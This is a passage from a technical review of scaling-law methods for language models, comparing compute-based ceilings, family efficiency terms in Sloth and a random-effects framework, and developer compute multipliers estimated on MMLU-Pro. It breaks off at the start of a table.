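The objection is strongest where the input and output benchmarks overlap. GSM8K consists of word problems that require arithmetic, so a capability score that includes it would make subtraction easy to predict. For this reason, Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K from the score when predicting the arithmetic tasks, as well as when predicting GSM8K itself. The score still predicted both arithmetic tasks much better than compute did, which is a fair reply to the objection.

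The formula for subtraction is odd, however. Its largest weights are 34 on XWinograd and 20 on HumanEval, and it has a weight of −8 on Winogrande. A rise of ten points on XWinograd would add 3.4 to the logit of subtraction accuracy, enough to take a model from 16% to 85%. Skill at resolving ambiguous references seems unlikely to have anything to do with subtraction. More likely, XWinograd scores happened to correlate with something else among the small models, such as the breadth of their training data. The formula still predicted the newer models' accuracy better than compute did, with a typical error of 11 points against 25. So the correlation is real, at least for base models of that period, but the weights don't show which skills produce which.

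Another part of the objection still holds, because a developer can raise the capability score without a matching rise in ability elsewhere by training on leaked benchmark questions or on data chosen to resemble them. Ruan and colleagues list contamination among the factors their assumptions ignore. Training compute has many faults as a predictor, but leaked tests don't inflate it.

The developer chooses training compute before training starts, but the capability score S can be measured only after the model has been trained and tested. The score therefore cannot be used to decide how large a model to train, which is the decision scaling laws were first meant to inform. Forecasting an untrained model with this method would require estimating S from planned compute using a family line, which reintroduces the uncertainty in the family's slope. Ruan and colleagues accept this limitation and apply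 the method mainly to questions about what happens after pretraining.

The capability score works well for questions such as whether chain-of-thought prompting becomes more valuable as models improve. In the paper's GSM8K results, a tenfold rise in Llama-2-equivalent compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 3.0 without chain of thought and by 7.7 with it. A single family has too few models to establish this difference, but the score puts models from all 21 families on one curve. Twelve well-chosen models out of the 47 were enough to recover the main trends.

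### A ceiling fitted to compute alone

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) returns to compute as the only predictor, with no family term or capability score. Its curve instead predicts how well the best post-trained models perform at a given pretraining compute budget.

Zhang and colleagues took their data mainly from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. The benchmarks are BBH, GPQA, MATH Level 5 (the hardest MATH problems), IFEval (following instructions exactly), MuSR (multi-step reasoning about short stories) and MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU). The study covers about 7,000 checkpoints, or released versions of models. Roughly 5,000 come from public leaderboards, and Zhang and colleagues evaluated the rest themselves.

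Most checkpoints are versions of a few base models, post-trained by different people. More than 600 derive from Llama 3 8B alone. Each is assigned the pretraining compute of its base model, so the thousands of checkpoints have only a limited number of distinct compute values. The data therefore provide much more evidence about post-training than about compute.

For each benchmark, the researchers fit an S-curve that can only rise with compute:

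q(z) = y0 + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz))), with β ≥ 0

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y0 is the floor, and y0 + L the highest score the curve can reach. They want q(z) to be the 98th percentile, the score that 98% of models with that compute do not exceed. Ordinary least squares would draw the curve through the middle of the points, so they use a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss. With y for a model's score, the loss is

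0.98 × (y − q) if the model lies above the curve

0.02 × (q − y) if it lies below

A model above the curve costs 49 times as much as one the same distance below. To see why this yields the 98th percentile, take 100 models with equal compute, two of them above the curve. Raising the curve by a small amount d saves 2 × 0.98 × d = 1.96d on those two and costs 98 × 0.02 × d = 1.96d on the rest. The two effects cancel, so the curve is at its best height. With five models above it, raising the curve would save 4.9d and cost 1.9d, and the fit would move up. (The actual fit rounds off the corner in the loss and adds a small penalty on the parameters, for numerical reasons.)

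Using the best score at each level of compute would favor base models with more derivatives, because a maximum grows with the number of attempts. A base model with 600 derivatives would look better than an equally good one with ten. The maximum can also depend on a single outlier. One version of Llama 3.2 1B, named "Benchmaxx", scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best versions of that base model scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues don't say what caused this, but a capability score calculated from such results would rate a one-billion-parameter model alongside far larger ones. The 98th percentile is largely unaffected by this outlier.

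To test the curve, the researchers sorted the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last covering January–March 2025. They fitted the curve on one period and checked it on the next. Within each band of compute, 98% of the newer models should lie on or below the curve, and the calibration error is the average gap between the actual share and 98%. This error was 2.2 percentage points for the S-curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. A more flexible rising curve did no better than the S-curve, with an error of 2.4 points.

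These numbers look small partly because the target is 98% coverage. Coverage cannot go above 100%, so the error is only 2 points even if no model exceeds the curve. An average error of 2.2 points is about as large as the 2% of models that are supposed to lie above the curve. Adding compute as a predictor reduced the pinball loss, which also reflects how far models are from the curve, by 21%. Compute clearly helps, but these results do not show that it predicts the ceiling precisely, or where an individual model will fall below it.

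### Stable ceilings and a moving one

On four of the six benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), a ceiling fitted to one period still described the next. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, newer models exceeded the old ceiling more often than expected.

An unsigned reanalysis, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities — reproduction*, reimplemented the estimator from the paper's equations and ran it on the released data. About 4.5% of the newer models exceeded the old ceiling on the two drifting benchmarks, and about 0.6% did on the four stable ones, against a target of 2%.

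The first fit and the last test are less than a year apart, which is a short time for judging stability. A further check on some 2,400 models missing from the leaderboard is more reassuring. Zhang and colleagues found that the old ceilings still held for nearly all of these models. MATH Level 5 was again the main exception, and its ceiling rose mostly at the high-compute end.

The benchmarks differ in how much post-training raises scores. On MMLU-Pro, base models score fairly close to the ceiling for their compute, so post-training can add little and compute alone gives a durable ceiling. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, base models score far below the ceiling, which moves as developers get better at post-training. The moving ceiling is the more interesting result for comparing post-training recipes, because it measures improvement at constant pretraining compute.

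Families still matter when one looks at the ceiling. At 10^24 FLOPs, the fitted ceiling (the 98th percentile) is 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA. If several families have models near that compute, the ceiling mostly reflects the most efficient of them. The curve therefore describes what a developer with a good recipe can expect, but it can't be used to tell whether a particular developer has one.

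The result also depends on the tests. On the first version of the leaderboard, ceilings had stopped moving by the third period, and they still rose clearly with compute only on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the other benchmarks were too old or contaminated. Six of the eight benchmarks in Ruan and colleagues' capability score come from that leaderboard, so a score built on them would have trouble separating recent post-trained models, whatever their compute. Among frontier models, the ceiling on the hardest GPQA questions rises with compute, but Zhang and colleagues did not see this pattern on MATH Level 5 or on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

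### Base models that fall out of order

Zhang and colleagues ordered the leaderboard's official base models by training compute and counted how often the score dropped from one model to the next. If compute determined ability, it would never drop. The score dropped in 27 to 36% of steps, depending on the benchmark, while the ceiling of post-trained models dropped in 5 to 6%. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential much more reliably than it predicts the model's raw score after pretraining.

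That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison overstates it. The base-model figure compares single models, each with its own noise, and neighbours in the ordering often come from different families. Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B, for example, are neighbours that show how much two recipes can differ at similar compute. The ceiling summarises many checkpoints at each level, and a high percentile of a large group is bound to be smoother than any one member. Some of the improvement from 30% to 5% would therefore appear even if post-training did nothing to bring out hidden potential. Separating the two explanations would require comparing single post-trained models, matched by method, with their own base models.

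Zhang and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on their six benchmarks, and three components explained about 95% of the variation. The upper limit of scores on the first component rose with compute, but it was almost flat for the second and third.

Ruan and colleagues' base models show a similar pattern. Their second component falls by 0.15 for each tenfold rise in compute in Llama 2, rises by 0.18 in Pythia and barely changes in Qwen1.5. The two analyses use different benchmarks, so their components are not the same quantities. But in both, compute tracks general ability and has little consistent relationship with the other components across families. Those other components greatly improved the predictions for word unscrambling and subtraction, and they must come from the training recipe.

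## One shared slope and an efficiency term for each family

Fitting a separate slope for each family, as Ruan and colleagues do, requires several models from every family, but many developers release only one or two. Owen's single curve requires no family data, but it doesn't distinguish good training recipes from poor ones. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) instead assumes that extra compute helps every family at the same rate and that families differ only in their capability at a given amount of compute. One released model is then enough to estimate a family's level, and the fit can forecast the capability of a larger model in that family before anyone trains it.

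### An equation from the economics of production

Sloth (the name comes from "Skills Scaling Laws") splits capability into a few skills and gives each skill its own equation. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the level of skill k is

θ_k = α_k + β1_k ln N + β2_k ln D + β3_k (ln N × ln D)

The three slopes β are the same for every family. Only the intercept α_k depends on the family, which has one such number for each skill. A second equation turns the skills into a benchmark score:

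score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(λ · θ + b)))

Here g is the score that guessing would earn, λ holds the benchmark's weights on the skills, and b is higher for easier benchmarks.

The first equation comes from stochastic frontier analysis, a branch of economics that measures how efficiently firms turn inputs into output. It is a translog production function, which allows the effect of one input to depend on the amount of another. In a factory, for example, extra labour can raise output more when there are more machines. In Sloth, the firm is a model family, the inputs are parameters and tokens, and the output is a skill. The intercept is the family's efficiency, and it captures everything particular to the family, including data quality and post-training. Economists usually measure how far a firm falls short of the best achievable output. Sloth has no such frontier, so its intercepts only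 compare families with each other.

The ordinary compute curve is the special case where β1 = β2 and β3 = 0, so a skill depends only on ln N + ln D, which is ln(C/6). With the product term, the gain from a larger model is β1 + β3 ln D, which changes with the number of tokens. A curve based on compute alone can't express this. Maia Polo and colleagues added the term after plotting scores on MMLU-Pro and BBH. Pythia's scores barely rise with model size, while those of Qwen2, which Alibaba trained on far more tokens, rise steeply. Token counts may therefore explain some of the variation in Ruan and colleagues' free slopes. But Pythia's scores are probably nearly flat partly because of a floor effect, which the S-curve already allows for.

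### How one model places a family

The slopes and benchmark weights can all come from other families, so a new family adds only one unknown per skill. One model's scores on six or twelve benchmarks are more than enough to estimate three or four unknowns.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose there is one skill, one four-option benchmark with a weight of 1, and a shared slope of 0.5 for ln N. A family's 8B model scores 50%. Removing the guessing share leaves (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.33, whose logit is −0.69. For a 70B model trained on the same tokens, the logit rises by 0.5 × ln(70/8) = 1.08 to 0.39. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.60, and restoring the guessing share gives a forecast score of 70%.

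The calculation does not need the family's intercept, which cancels because both models share it. The forecast is the small model's capability level plus the average gain from scale, so anything unusual about the small model carries over into the forecast for the large one.

Sharing skills across benchmarks also reduces the number of parameters to fit. With three skills and 12 benchmarks, each new family adds three parameters to Sloth, compared with 12 for a model with a separate family intercept on every benchmark. For 30 families, Sloth has 159 parameters in total and the other model has 396.

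### Forecasting the larger models of a family

The dataset extends that of Ruan and colleagues to 30 families. Of these, 28 have scores on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 17 on the second and 15 on both. The 12 benchmarks are the six from each version. Counting base and post-trained models as separate families raises the number of families to 53.

For each test family, the researchers hid every model except the smallest, fitted the equations to the remaining data, and forecast the hidden scores. When they tested a base family, they also removed its instruction-tuned version, and vice versa, so that Llama 3 Instruct's scores, for example, could not help predict Llama 3's. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points, from the paper's February 2025 version. The rows marked "best of four" use whichever number of skills or components, from one to four, had the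 lowest error.

| Method | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| One compute curve for all families | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| Compute with a shared slope and a family intercept on each benchmark | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Parameters and tokens entered separately, no shared skills | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Principal components forecast from compute (best of four) | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Sloth with a fixed S-curve (best of four) | 5.1 | 3.6 |
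| Sloth with a learned curve (best of four) | 4.1 | 2.9 |

Most of Sloth's improvement over the plain compute curve comes from the family intercept. On the first leaderboard, adding the intercept reduces error by 2.9 points, and the rest of Sloth reduces it by another 0.8. On the second leaderboard, the reductions are 1.1 and 0.9 points.

The second step is also less secure. Maia Polo and colleagues report Sloth with one to four skills, and four works best on one leaderboard and two on the other. Choosing the number of skills by test error makes the method look slightly better than it is. The full version also replaces the S-curve with a small neural network whose output can only rise, which helps where scores level off, as Yi-1.5's do on ARC-C and HellaSwag. With the ordinary S-curve, Sloth is slightly worse than the shared-slope compute model on the first leaderboard and slightly better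 on the second. The researchers use the S-curve version to interpret the skills.

The component-based baseline adapts Ruan and colleagues' method to a task they did not design it for. It forecasts each principal component from compute and then converts the components back into scores. Because the components are weighted sums of raw scores, the forecasts tend to rise too slowly with compute and to underestimate the scores of large models.

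A second experiment left the two smallest models of each family visible, the minimum needed to fit a separate slope for each family. The results are a good reason not to do so. On the first leaderboard, the compute model with free slopes missed Falcon by 20.3 points and Qwen2 by 18.5, while Sloth with two skills missed them by 5.2 and 5.9. Falcon's two smallest models in this dataset are the 7B and the 40B, and a line through them implies an improbably steep climb to 180B.

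The same method can forecast performance on other tasks. The researchers estimated the skills of Llama 3 70B without using its scores, then predicted its HumanEval result from those skills with a regression fitted to other models, with what they call decent accuracy. When the 70B model's scores are available, Sloth's skills and Ruan and colleagues' components predict such tasks about equally well, so Sloth's advantage is in forecasting models that do not exist yet. Few models have been tested on AgentBench, so the researchers had to drop the family intercepts for that task to avoid overfitting.

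### Where a common intercept is enough

On some benchmarks the family term barely helps or makes forecasts worse. On GPQA, the forecast error is 2.6 points with the pooled compute curve and 2.5 with family intercepts. Family intercepts raise the error from 2.8 to 4.4 points on MuSR and from 6.4 to 9.0 on TruthfulQA. The smallest model of a family often scores close to chance on hard tests, so its result contains little information about the recipe. By contrast, on IFEval, which tests instruction following, family intercepts cut the error from 9.4 points to 5.1.

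Maia Polo and colleagues also ran Sloth with one intercept for all families. On a subset of benchmarks, it performed nearly as well as the full version, and they suggest that a general scaling law might hold for every family on those benchmarks. A common intercept looks less attractive when the errors are broken down by family. On the first leaderboard, the four-skill version with a common intercept had errors of 15 to 17 points for each of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, StarCoder2 and the early StableLM models. Family intercepts reduced those errors to between 1 and 10 points. Three of the four families specialise in code, which these benchmarks hardly test, so they look inefficient for their compute.

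The efficiency term matters much less for ordinary families. Falcon's error is 6.7 points without it and 6.5 with it, and Gemma's is 6.1 either way. Pythia's error rises from 1.5 to 7.4 with the term, presumably because its smallest model, with 70 million parameters, is a poor basis for predicting one with 12 billion. A common intercept can therefore have a low average error and still be badly wrong for a few families.

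### Which skills depend on the family

To interpret the skills, the researchers fitted three of them to the data from both leaderboards and named each based on the benchmarks with the largest weights. "Reasoning" draws on GSM8K, MATH Level 5, GPQA, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR. "Knowledge" draws on ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande, and "instruction following" mainly on IFEval.

Over the observed range of model sizes and token counts, knowledge rises much more with compute than reasoning or instruction following does. Knowledge therefore depends least on the model family, while reasoning and instruction following depend more on the training recipe. Reasoning rises mainly with model size and only slightly with training tokens.

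Instruction tuning raised the instruction-following skill in every family plotted, and by more than varying size and token count across their entire observed ranges did. This agrees with the moving ceiling on IFEval that Zhang and colleagues found. The effect on knowledge was small and inconsistent. For reasoning, the paper reports a moderate negative effect in one caption but no clear rule in the main text.

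These skill names need some caution because any model of this kind has many equally good solutions. Mixing the skills and adjusting the benchmark weights to match leaves every predicted score unchanged. The researchers prove that this is the only ambiguity in the fixed-curve version, then choose the mixture that gives the simplest pattern of weights. A family's efficiency in "reasoning" depends on that choice and on the number of skills. With two skills, instruction following blends into the others, and with four, the third skill can no longer be interpreted as instruction following.

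### Family efficiency as a random effect

Sloth treats each family's intercept as a fixed effect, a free number estimated from that family's own scores. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, by the five Sloth researchers and four others, keeps the equation for the skills but makes the intercept a random effect. Each family's set of intercepts is drawn from one normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 for every skill, so one unit of skill equals one standard deviation of the intercepts across families.

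The dataset is larger, with 285 models from 170 families, because many of the families are public fine-tunes. Families average 1.7 models each, and at least 55 have only one. With four skills, fixed effects would require estimating 680 family intercepts. The random-effects version instead estimates only the six correlations between skills, and averages over the possible family intercepts while fitting everything else.

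The researchers chose four skills by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. To keep the skills from mixing, they tied each one to an anchor benchmark that depends on that skill alone: MATH Level 5 for mathematics, IFEval for instruction following, HellaSwag for common sense, and BBH for logical and linguistic reasoning. This is a cleaner solution than Sloth's, although choosing the anchors still requires judgement.

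The framework also treats noise more carefully. A benchmark score is a draw from a beta distribution, which covers only the numbers between 0 and 1. Its mean μ follows the S-curve, and its variance is

μ(1 − μ) / (1 + φ)

where φ is a precision that each benchmark has for itself. If φ is 50, a model with an expected score of 50% has a standard deviation of 7 points, and one with an expected score of 95% has a standard deviation of 3. A three-point gap near the top of a benchmark is therefore stronger evidence than the same gap in the middle. The distribution also allows a score below chance, which has no logit after the correction for guessing.

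The main practical effect of the random intercept is shrinkage, which pulls the estimates for families with little data towards the average. In a simplified version with one skill and normal noise, suppose a family beats the average by a on n scores, and each score has a noise variance of v. The estimate of its advantage is then

a × n / (n + v)

Consider two families with the same observed advantage of 1.2 standard deviations, where the noise variance is 2. The family with one model and three relevant scores has an estimated advantage of 0.72 ± 0.63. The family with eight models and 24 scores has an estimated advantage of 1.11 ± 0.28. With a fixed effect, the estimate would be 1.2 for both.

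Shrinkage is the better default when most families have one or two models, because the most extreme raw scores are then often partly due to luck. But it underrates a family that really is exceptional. If Phi-1.5 were the only model in its family, shrinkage would pull the family's estimated efficiency towards the average, however good its recipe.

A family's strength in BBH has a correlation above 0.5 with its strength in both mathematics and common sense, so a good BBH result raises the estimate of its mathematical ability even if the family has no MATH score.

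Two assumptions make the estimates look more certain than they are. The first is that families are independent draws. Seven of the 170 are Qwen2 fine-tunes from a single series called calme, and they share most of their recipe. Assuming independence probably makes the standard errors of the slopes too small. The second assumption is that the equation gives a model's skills exactly from its family, size and tokens, so all the noise comes from the benchmarks. Falcon's uneven training is a counterexample. This assumption probably makes the uncertainty about each family too small.

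### Converting a family's advantage into tokens

The framework's slopes appear below with their standard errors in brackets. All are shared by all 170 families.

| Term | Mathematics (MATH) | Instruction following (IFEval) | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Logic and language (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln N | 0.432 (0.051) | 0.190 (0.055) | 0.840 (0.064) | 0.656 (0.107) |
| ln D | 0.774 (0.086) | 0.324 (0.088) | 0.384 (0.076) | 0.445 (0.154) |
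| ln N × ln D | 0.026 (0.024) | 0.154 (0.034) | −0.039 (0.015) | 0.010 (0.050) |

To convert a family's advantage into compute, we need the units of N and D, which the paper does not state next to the slopes. We can infer them from its table of optimal budgets, which gives 0.26 billion parameters and 0.63 trillion tokens as the best split for instruction following at 10^21 FLOPs. The slopes reproduce these figures if N is in billions, D is in trillions, and the logs are natural and unstandardised.

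For mathematics, the gain from multiplying the tokens by m is therefore

(0.774 + 0.026 ln N) × ln m

At one billion parameters ln N is zero, so the product term disappears and the slope is 0.774. Setting the gain equal to one standard deviation gives

m = e^(1/0.774) ≈ 3.6

An average family would thus need 3.6 times as many tokens to match the mathematics performance of a family one standard deviation above it. With N fixed, the compute multiplier is also 3.6. Including the product term lowers it slightly, to 3.4 at 7 billion parameters and 3.1 at 70 billion, but the data are also consistent with no change. The uncertainty in the main slope matters more, because its 95% interval gives multipliers from 2.9 to 5.2.

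The result depends heavily on the skill and on how the average family uses the extra compute. The next table repeats the calculation for a model the size of Llama 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens. Each number is the compute multiplier equivalent to one standard deviation of family advantage.

| Skill | Extra compute spent on tokens | Extra compute spent on parameters |
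|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Instruction following | 5.0 | 29 |
| Common sense | 26 | 3.4 |
| Logic and language | 8.6 | 4.5 |

Even with one slope for all families, then, "one standard deviation more efficient" has no single equivalent in compute. The extreme entries are also extrapolations, since 26 times 2 trillion tokens is 52 trillion, and the researchers cap their own optimal budgets at 15 trillion.

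### Two models, opposite slopes

Sloth and its successor, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, differ on how model size and training tokens affect capability. In Sloth, reasoning depends mostly on size, and knowledge depends on both. In the later framework, mathematics depends more on tokens and common sense more on size. For about 2 × 10^23 FLOPs, Sloth's optimal allocation is 72 billion parameters and 0.45 trillion tokens for reasoning, but 2 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for knowledge. For a slightly larger budget, the later framework's optimal allocation is 2.8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics, but 180 billion parameters and 0.24 trillion tokens for common sense.

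The two papers define their skills differently (Sloth's reasoning includes both MATH and BBH) and use different datasets. Still, they reach opposite results for Sloth's knowledge and the framework's common sense, which share their main benchmarks. The later paper cites some outside support for its result, from experiments by Roberts and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning tasks favoured tokens and knowledge questions favoured parameters.

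The effect of tokens is hard to estimate partly because most developers train all sizes of a family on the same number of tokens, as Meta did with Llama 2. In such a family, the effect of tokens can't be separated from the family's fixed intercept. Sloth therefore has to estimate its token slope mainly from the few families whose token counts vary, such as Falcon and Qwen1.5, and the training recipe may also vary within those families.

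A random effect also uses comparisons between families, which provide far more variation in tokens. But it requires the extra assumption that a family's efficiency is unrelated to its token count. This is doubtful, because newer families tend to use both more tokens and better data. The slope of 0.774 would then include some of the improvement from better recipes and be too steep. If so, the true multiplier for one standard deviation in mathematics is higher than 3.6.

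How much of an improvement is attributed to scale rather than to the training recipe depends directly on the token slope, which is the hardest slope to estimate. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, a difference of 2.0 in ln D. If the token slope were 0.6 instead of 0.8, Llama 3's estimated family advantage over Llama 2 in mathematics would be 0.4 standard deviations larger.

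### Yi-1.5 against Yi-1.5-chat

Because each family's intercepts are random effects, the framework can calculate a posterior distribution for them once the slopes are known. This distribution shows which values remain plausible given the family's scores. To compare two families, the researchers draw many values from each family's posterior. The share of draws in which the first family is ahead estimates the probability that it is better at the skill, at equal size and tokens.

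They illustrate this with Yi-1.5, a family of base models from the Chinese company 01.AI, and Yi-1.5-chat, the same models after post-training for conversation. The chat models are clearly better at following instructions, but the two families barely differ in the other three skills. The researchers see a possible small gain in mathematics, whereas Sloth had found mixed or negative effects on reasoning.

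The example suits the method unusually well because each chat model has the same size and pretraining tokens as its base model. The slopes therefore cancel, and the difference between the intercepts is the effect of post-training alone. The researchers also raise the question of how Llama 3 compares with Qwen2, which would be harder to answer because the two families have different token counts and the comparison needs the disputed token slope. The sampling procedure treats the estimated slopes as exact, so the resulting probabilities would be too close to 0 or 1.

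### The assumption of equal slopes

Both models assume that families share their slopes, and neither tests this directly. Much of the spread in the slopes Ruan and colleagues found, which seems to contradict the assumption, came from using raw scores. Equal slopes are more plausible in a model with an S-curve and several skills.

Forecasts also give some support to the shared-slope assumption. The random-effect framework produced 95% prediction intervals for about ten larger held-out models, including Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and Yi-1.5 34B, and nearly all the observed scores fell inside them. Most intervals were narrow, except on GPQA and MuSR, and their width came mainly from benchmark scatter. This is reassuring for forecasting, but an interval can contain the observed score even when a family's slope is somewhat off.

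A small error in the slope matters more when comparing efficiency. Suppose a family's true slope for ln N in mathematics is 0.60, while the shared slope at 2 trillion tokens is 0.45. From 7 to 70 billion parameters, the family gains 0.35 standard deviations more than the equation predicts. An analyst with only the 70B model would rate the family's recipe 0.35 standard deviations higher than one with only the 7B model, a difference equivalent to using about 1.5 times as many tokens. The fit can't detect this error in the many families that have only one model, so their intercepts may partly reflect which size the developer released. The slopes do appear to differ between generations of Llama.

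Post-training is another likely source of unequal slopes. Zhang and colleagues found that the ceiling on MATH Level 5 rose mostly at high compute, so the slope changed as well as the level. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* lists family-specific slopes as future work because base models and their post-trained variants may gain differently from additional parameters or tokens.

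Random slopes would be the natural way to let the slope vary by family. Each family's slopes would come from a shared distribution, so a family with one model would stay near the average, while families with many sizes, such as Pythia or Qwen1.5, could depart from it. This would avoid both the unstable two-point fits of the Falcon test and the restriction to a single slope. But the 285 models would need to contain enough information to estimate how slopes vary, and almost all of that information would come from the few families with many sizes.

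The framework's researchers also want to replace benchmark averages with results on individual questions, which could reduce the noise. *Item Response Scaling Laws*, by Truong, Tu and colleagues, applies item response theory to such results to estimate scaling laws with fewer resources. Question-level data would measure each model's skills more precisely, but a family with one model would still have no slope of its own.

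## Comparing developers across 809 models

Mertens and colleagues also used one shared slope, but they gave each company a single efficiency term, however many model families it had trained. They fitted scores on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether leading companies have a "secret sauce", meaning proprietary methods that get more capability from the same compute.

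### One slope, three periods, ten developers

The regression is

Y = β0 + β × log10(C) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

Y is the logit of the model's MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. All models share the slope β. The term δ_t depends on whether the model was released in October 2022 to September 2023 (the baseline), October 2023 to June 2024, or July 2024 to March 2025. The term ν_j is the developer effect, and ε is the individual model's residual.

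Ten developers each have their own term: Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, 01.AI and Alibaba (as Qwen). The researchers sort the other developers into three groups by the average compute of their models. The group with the lowest average is the baseline for all developer effects.

Llama 2 70B shows how the pieces fit together. Its log compute is 23.9, the fitted slope is 0.789, the constant is −21.10 and Meta's effect is 0.535, so the regression predicts

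−21.10 + 0.789 × 23.9 + 0.535 = −1.71

which is a score of 15%. The model actually scored 30.2%, a logit of −0.84, so ε is 0.87. Llama 2 70B did as well as a typical Meta model with about 13 times its compute.

The main table doesn't list a separate effect for Mistral. To be listed separately, a company needed either more than three models in the data, with at least one scoring above 30% after correction, or well-known, high-performing models. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were included under the second criterion. Mertens and colleagues report similar results when they add Mistral, IBM or Tencent to the list, but they don't give a multiplier for Mistral.

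### Where the compute figures come from

Most of the models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which lists scores, parameter counts and upload dates but no token counts. The researchers collected the token counts by hand from model cards and papers. Another 87 models come from TIGER Lab, which created MMLU-Pro, although developers reported some of those scores themselves.

"Compute Efficiency of Language Model Families" uses token counts for 211 base models, which underlie 770 entries on the leaderboard. Most of the dataset therefore consists of derivatives, and each derivative is assigned the training compute of its base model. A hobbyist's fine-tune of a Qwen model has Alibaba's compute and much of Alibaba's recipe, but presumably counts as the hobbyist's work. If so, the baseline group of small developers includes many models built on Qwen and Llama, which would make Alibaba's and Meta's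 advantages look smaller than they are.

For 16 models without published counts, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from *Models Table*, a public list at LifeArchitect.ai, and they acknowledge substantial uncertainty in them. Such estimates can be rough. For example, a dataset from Epoch AI puts GLM-4's training compute at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten, based on the ten trillion training tokens its developer disclosed and someone else's guess of 200 billion parameters. In the regression, a tenfold overestimate of compute makes a model look ten times less efficient.

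Estimating compute from a model's ability would also make the regression partly circular, because scores would be regressed partly on themselves. For example, *Compute-intensive models*, another public dataset, lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOPs and notes that this figure was inferred from benchmark scores. Mertens and colleagues did not use this dataset for their secret models.

Compute estimates can be wrong even for public models. Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek V3 at 10^25.8 FLOPs, which is what 6ND gives for its 14.8 trillion training tokens if N counts all 671 billion parameters. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of them on each token. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, at 4 × 10^24 FLOPs, about a sixteenth as much. If a quarter of DeepSeek's models in the data had an error of this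 size, correcting those errors would double the company's multiplier with the slope unchanged.

The researchers excluded ten reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores depend partly on compute used while answering, which 6ND does not count. When they put the ten back, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) supports the exclusion. It finds that a frontier model's performance depends on how much compute it gets while answering and how that compute is allocated. For the same reason, these developer effects cannot simply be extended to today's frontier models, most of which reason at length before answering.

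### Multipliers and their margins

Here, a company's compute multiplier is how many times as much compute as that company small developers would need to reach the same score. For Meta it is 10^(0.535/0.789), or 4.8.

A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated effect. Meta's standard error is 0.278, so the interval for its effect runs from −0.01 to 1.08, which corresponds to a multiplier between about 1 and 23. The table gives the intervals for all ten companies, ordered from lowest to highest multiplier.

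| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 4.8 | 1.0 to 23 |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6.2 | 2.0 to 19 |
| Qwen | 0.667 (0.198) | 7.0 | 2.3 to 22 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 8.7 | 0.2 to 380 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 (0.159) | 23 | 9 to 57 |
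| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 61 | 37 to 99 |
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 62 | 41 to 92 |

All ten companies come out ahead of small developers, but for five of them the interval includes 1, or very nearly does. The intervals in the middle of the table overlap so much that the order from Meta to xAI means little. For example, xAI has a higher multiplier than OpenAI or Anthropic, but its Grok 3 and Grok 4 models were probably inefficient for their size, according to Epoch AI's essay.

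The narrow intervals at the bottom of the table are misleading. Mertens and colleagues cluster their standard errors by developer, which allows for related errors among one company's models. But each company's own term forces the remainders ε of its models to add up to zero, so the clustered formula does not account for how few models the company has. The width of each interval therefore depends mostly on uncertainty about the slope, multiplied by the distance between the company's average compute and the baseline's. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have wide intervals because they train very large models, while Microsoft and Nvidia have narrow ones because their models are closer in size to the baseline. All ten intervals also leave out uncertainty in the slope in the denominator, which has a 95% interval of 0.41 to 1.17.

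The three most efficient companies in the table are known for small open models. Companies that train larger models tend to have lower multipliers, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Microsoft's effect probably comes mostly from its Phi models.

### Qwen against Meta in four samples

By these figures, Meta would need about 1.5 times as much compute as Alibaba (7.0 / 4.8) to reach the same score. Mertens and colleagues also fitted the regression to only the 122 models from the ten major developers, and then separately to the half of those models that used less compute and the half that used more. The next table gives the compute Meta would need relative to each of three other companies. A figure below 1 means Meta is more efficient.

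| Sample | Slope | Qwen | DeepSeek | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
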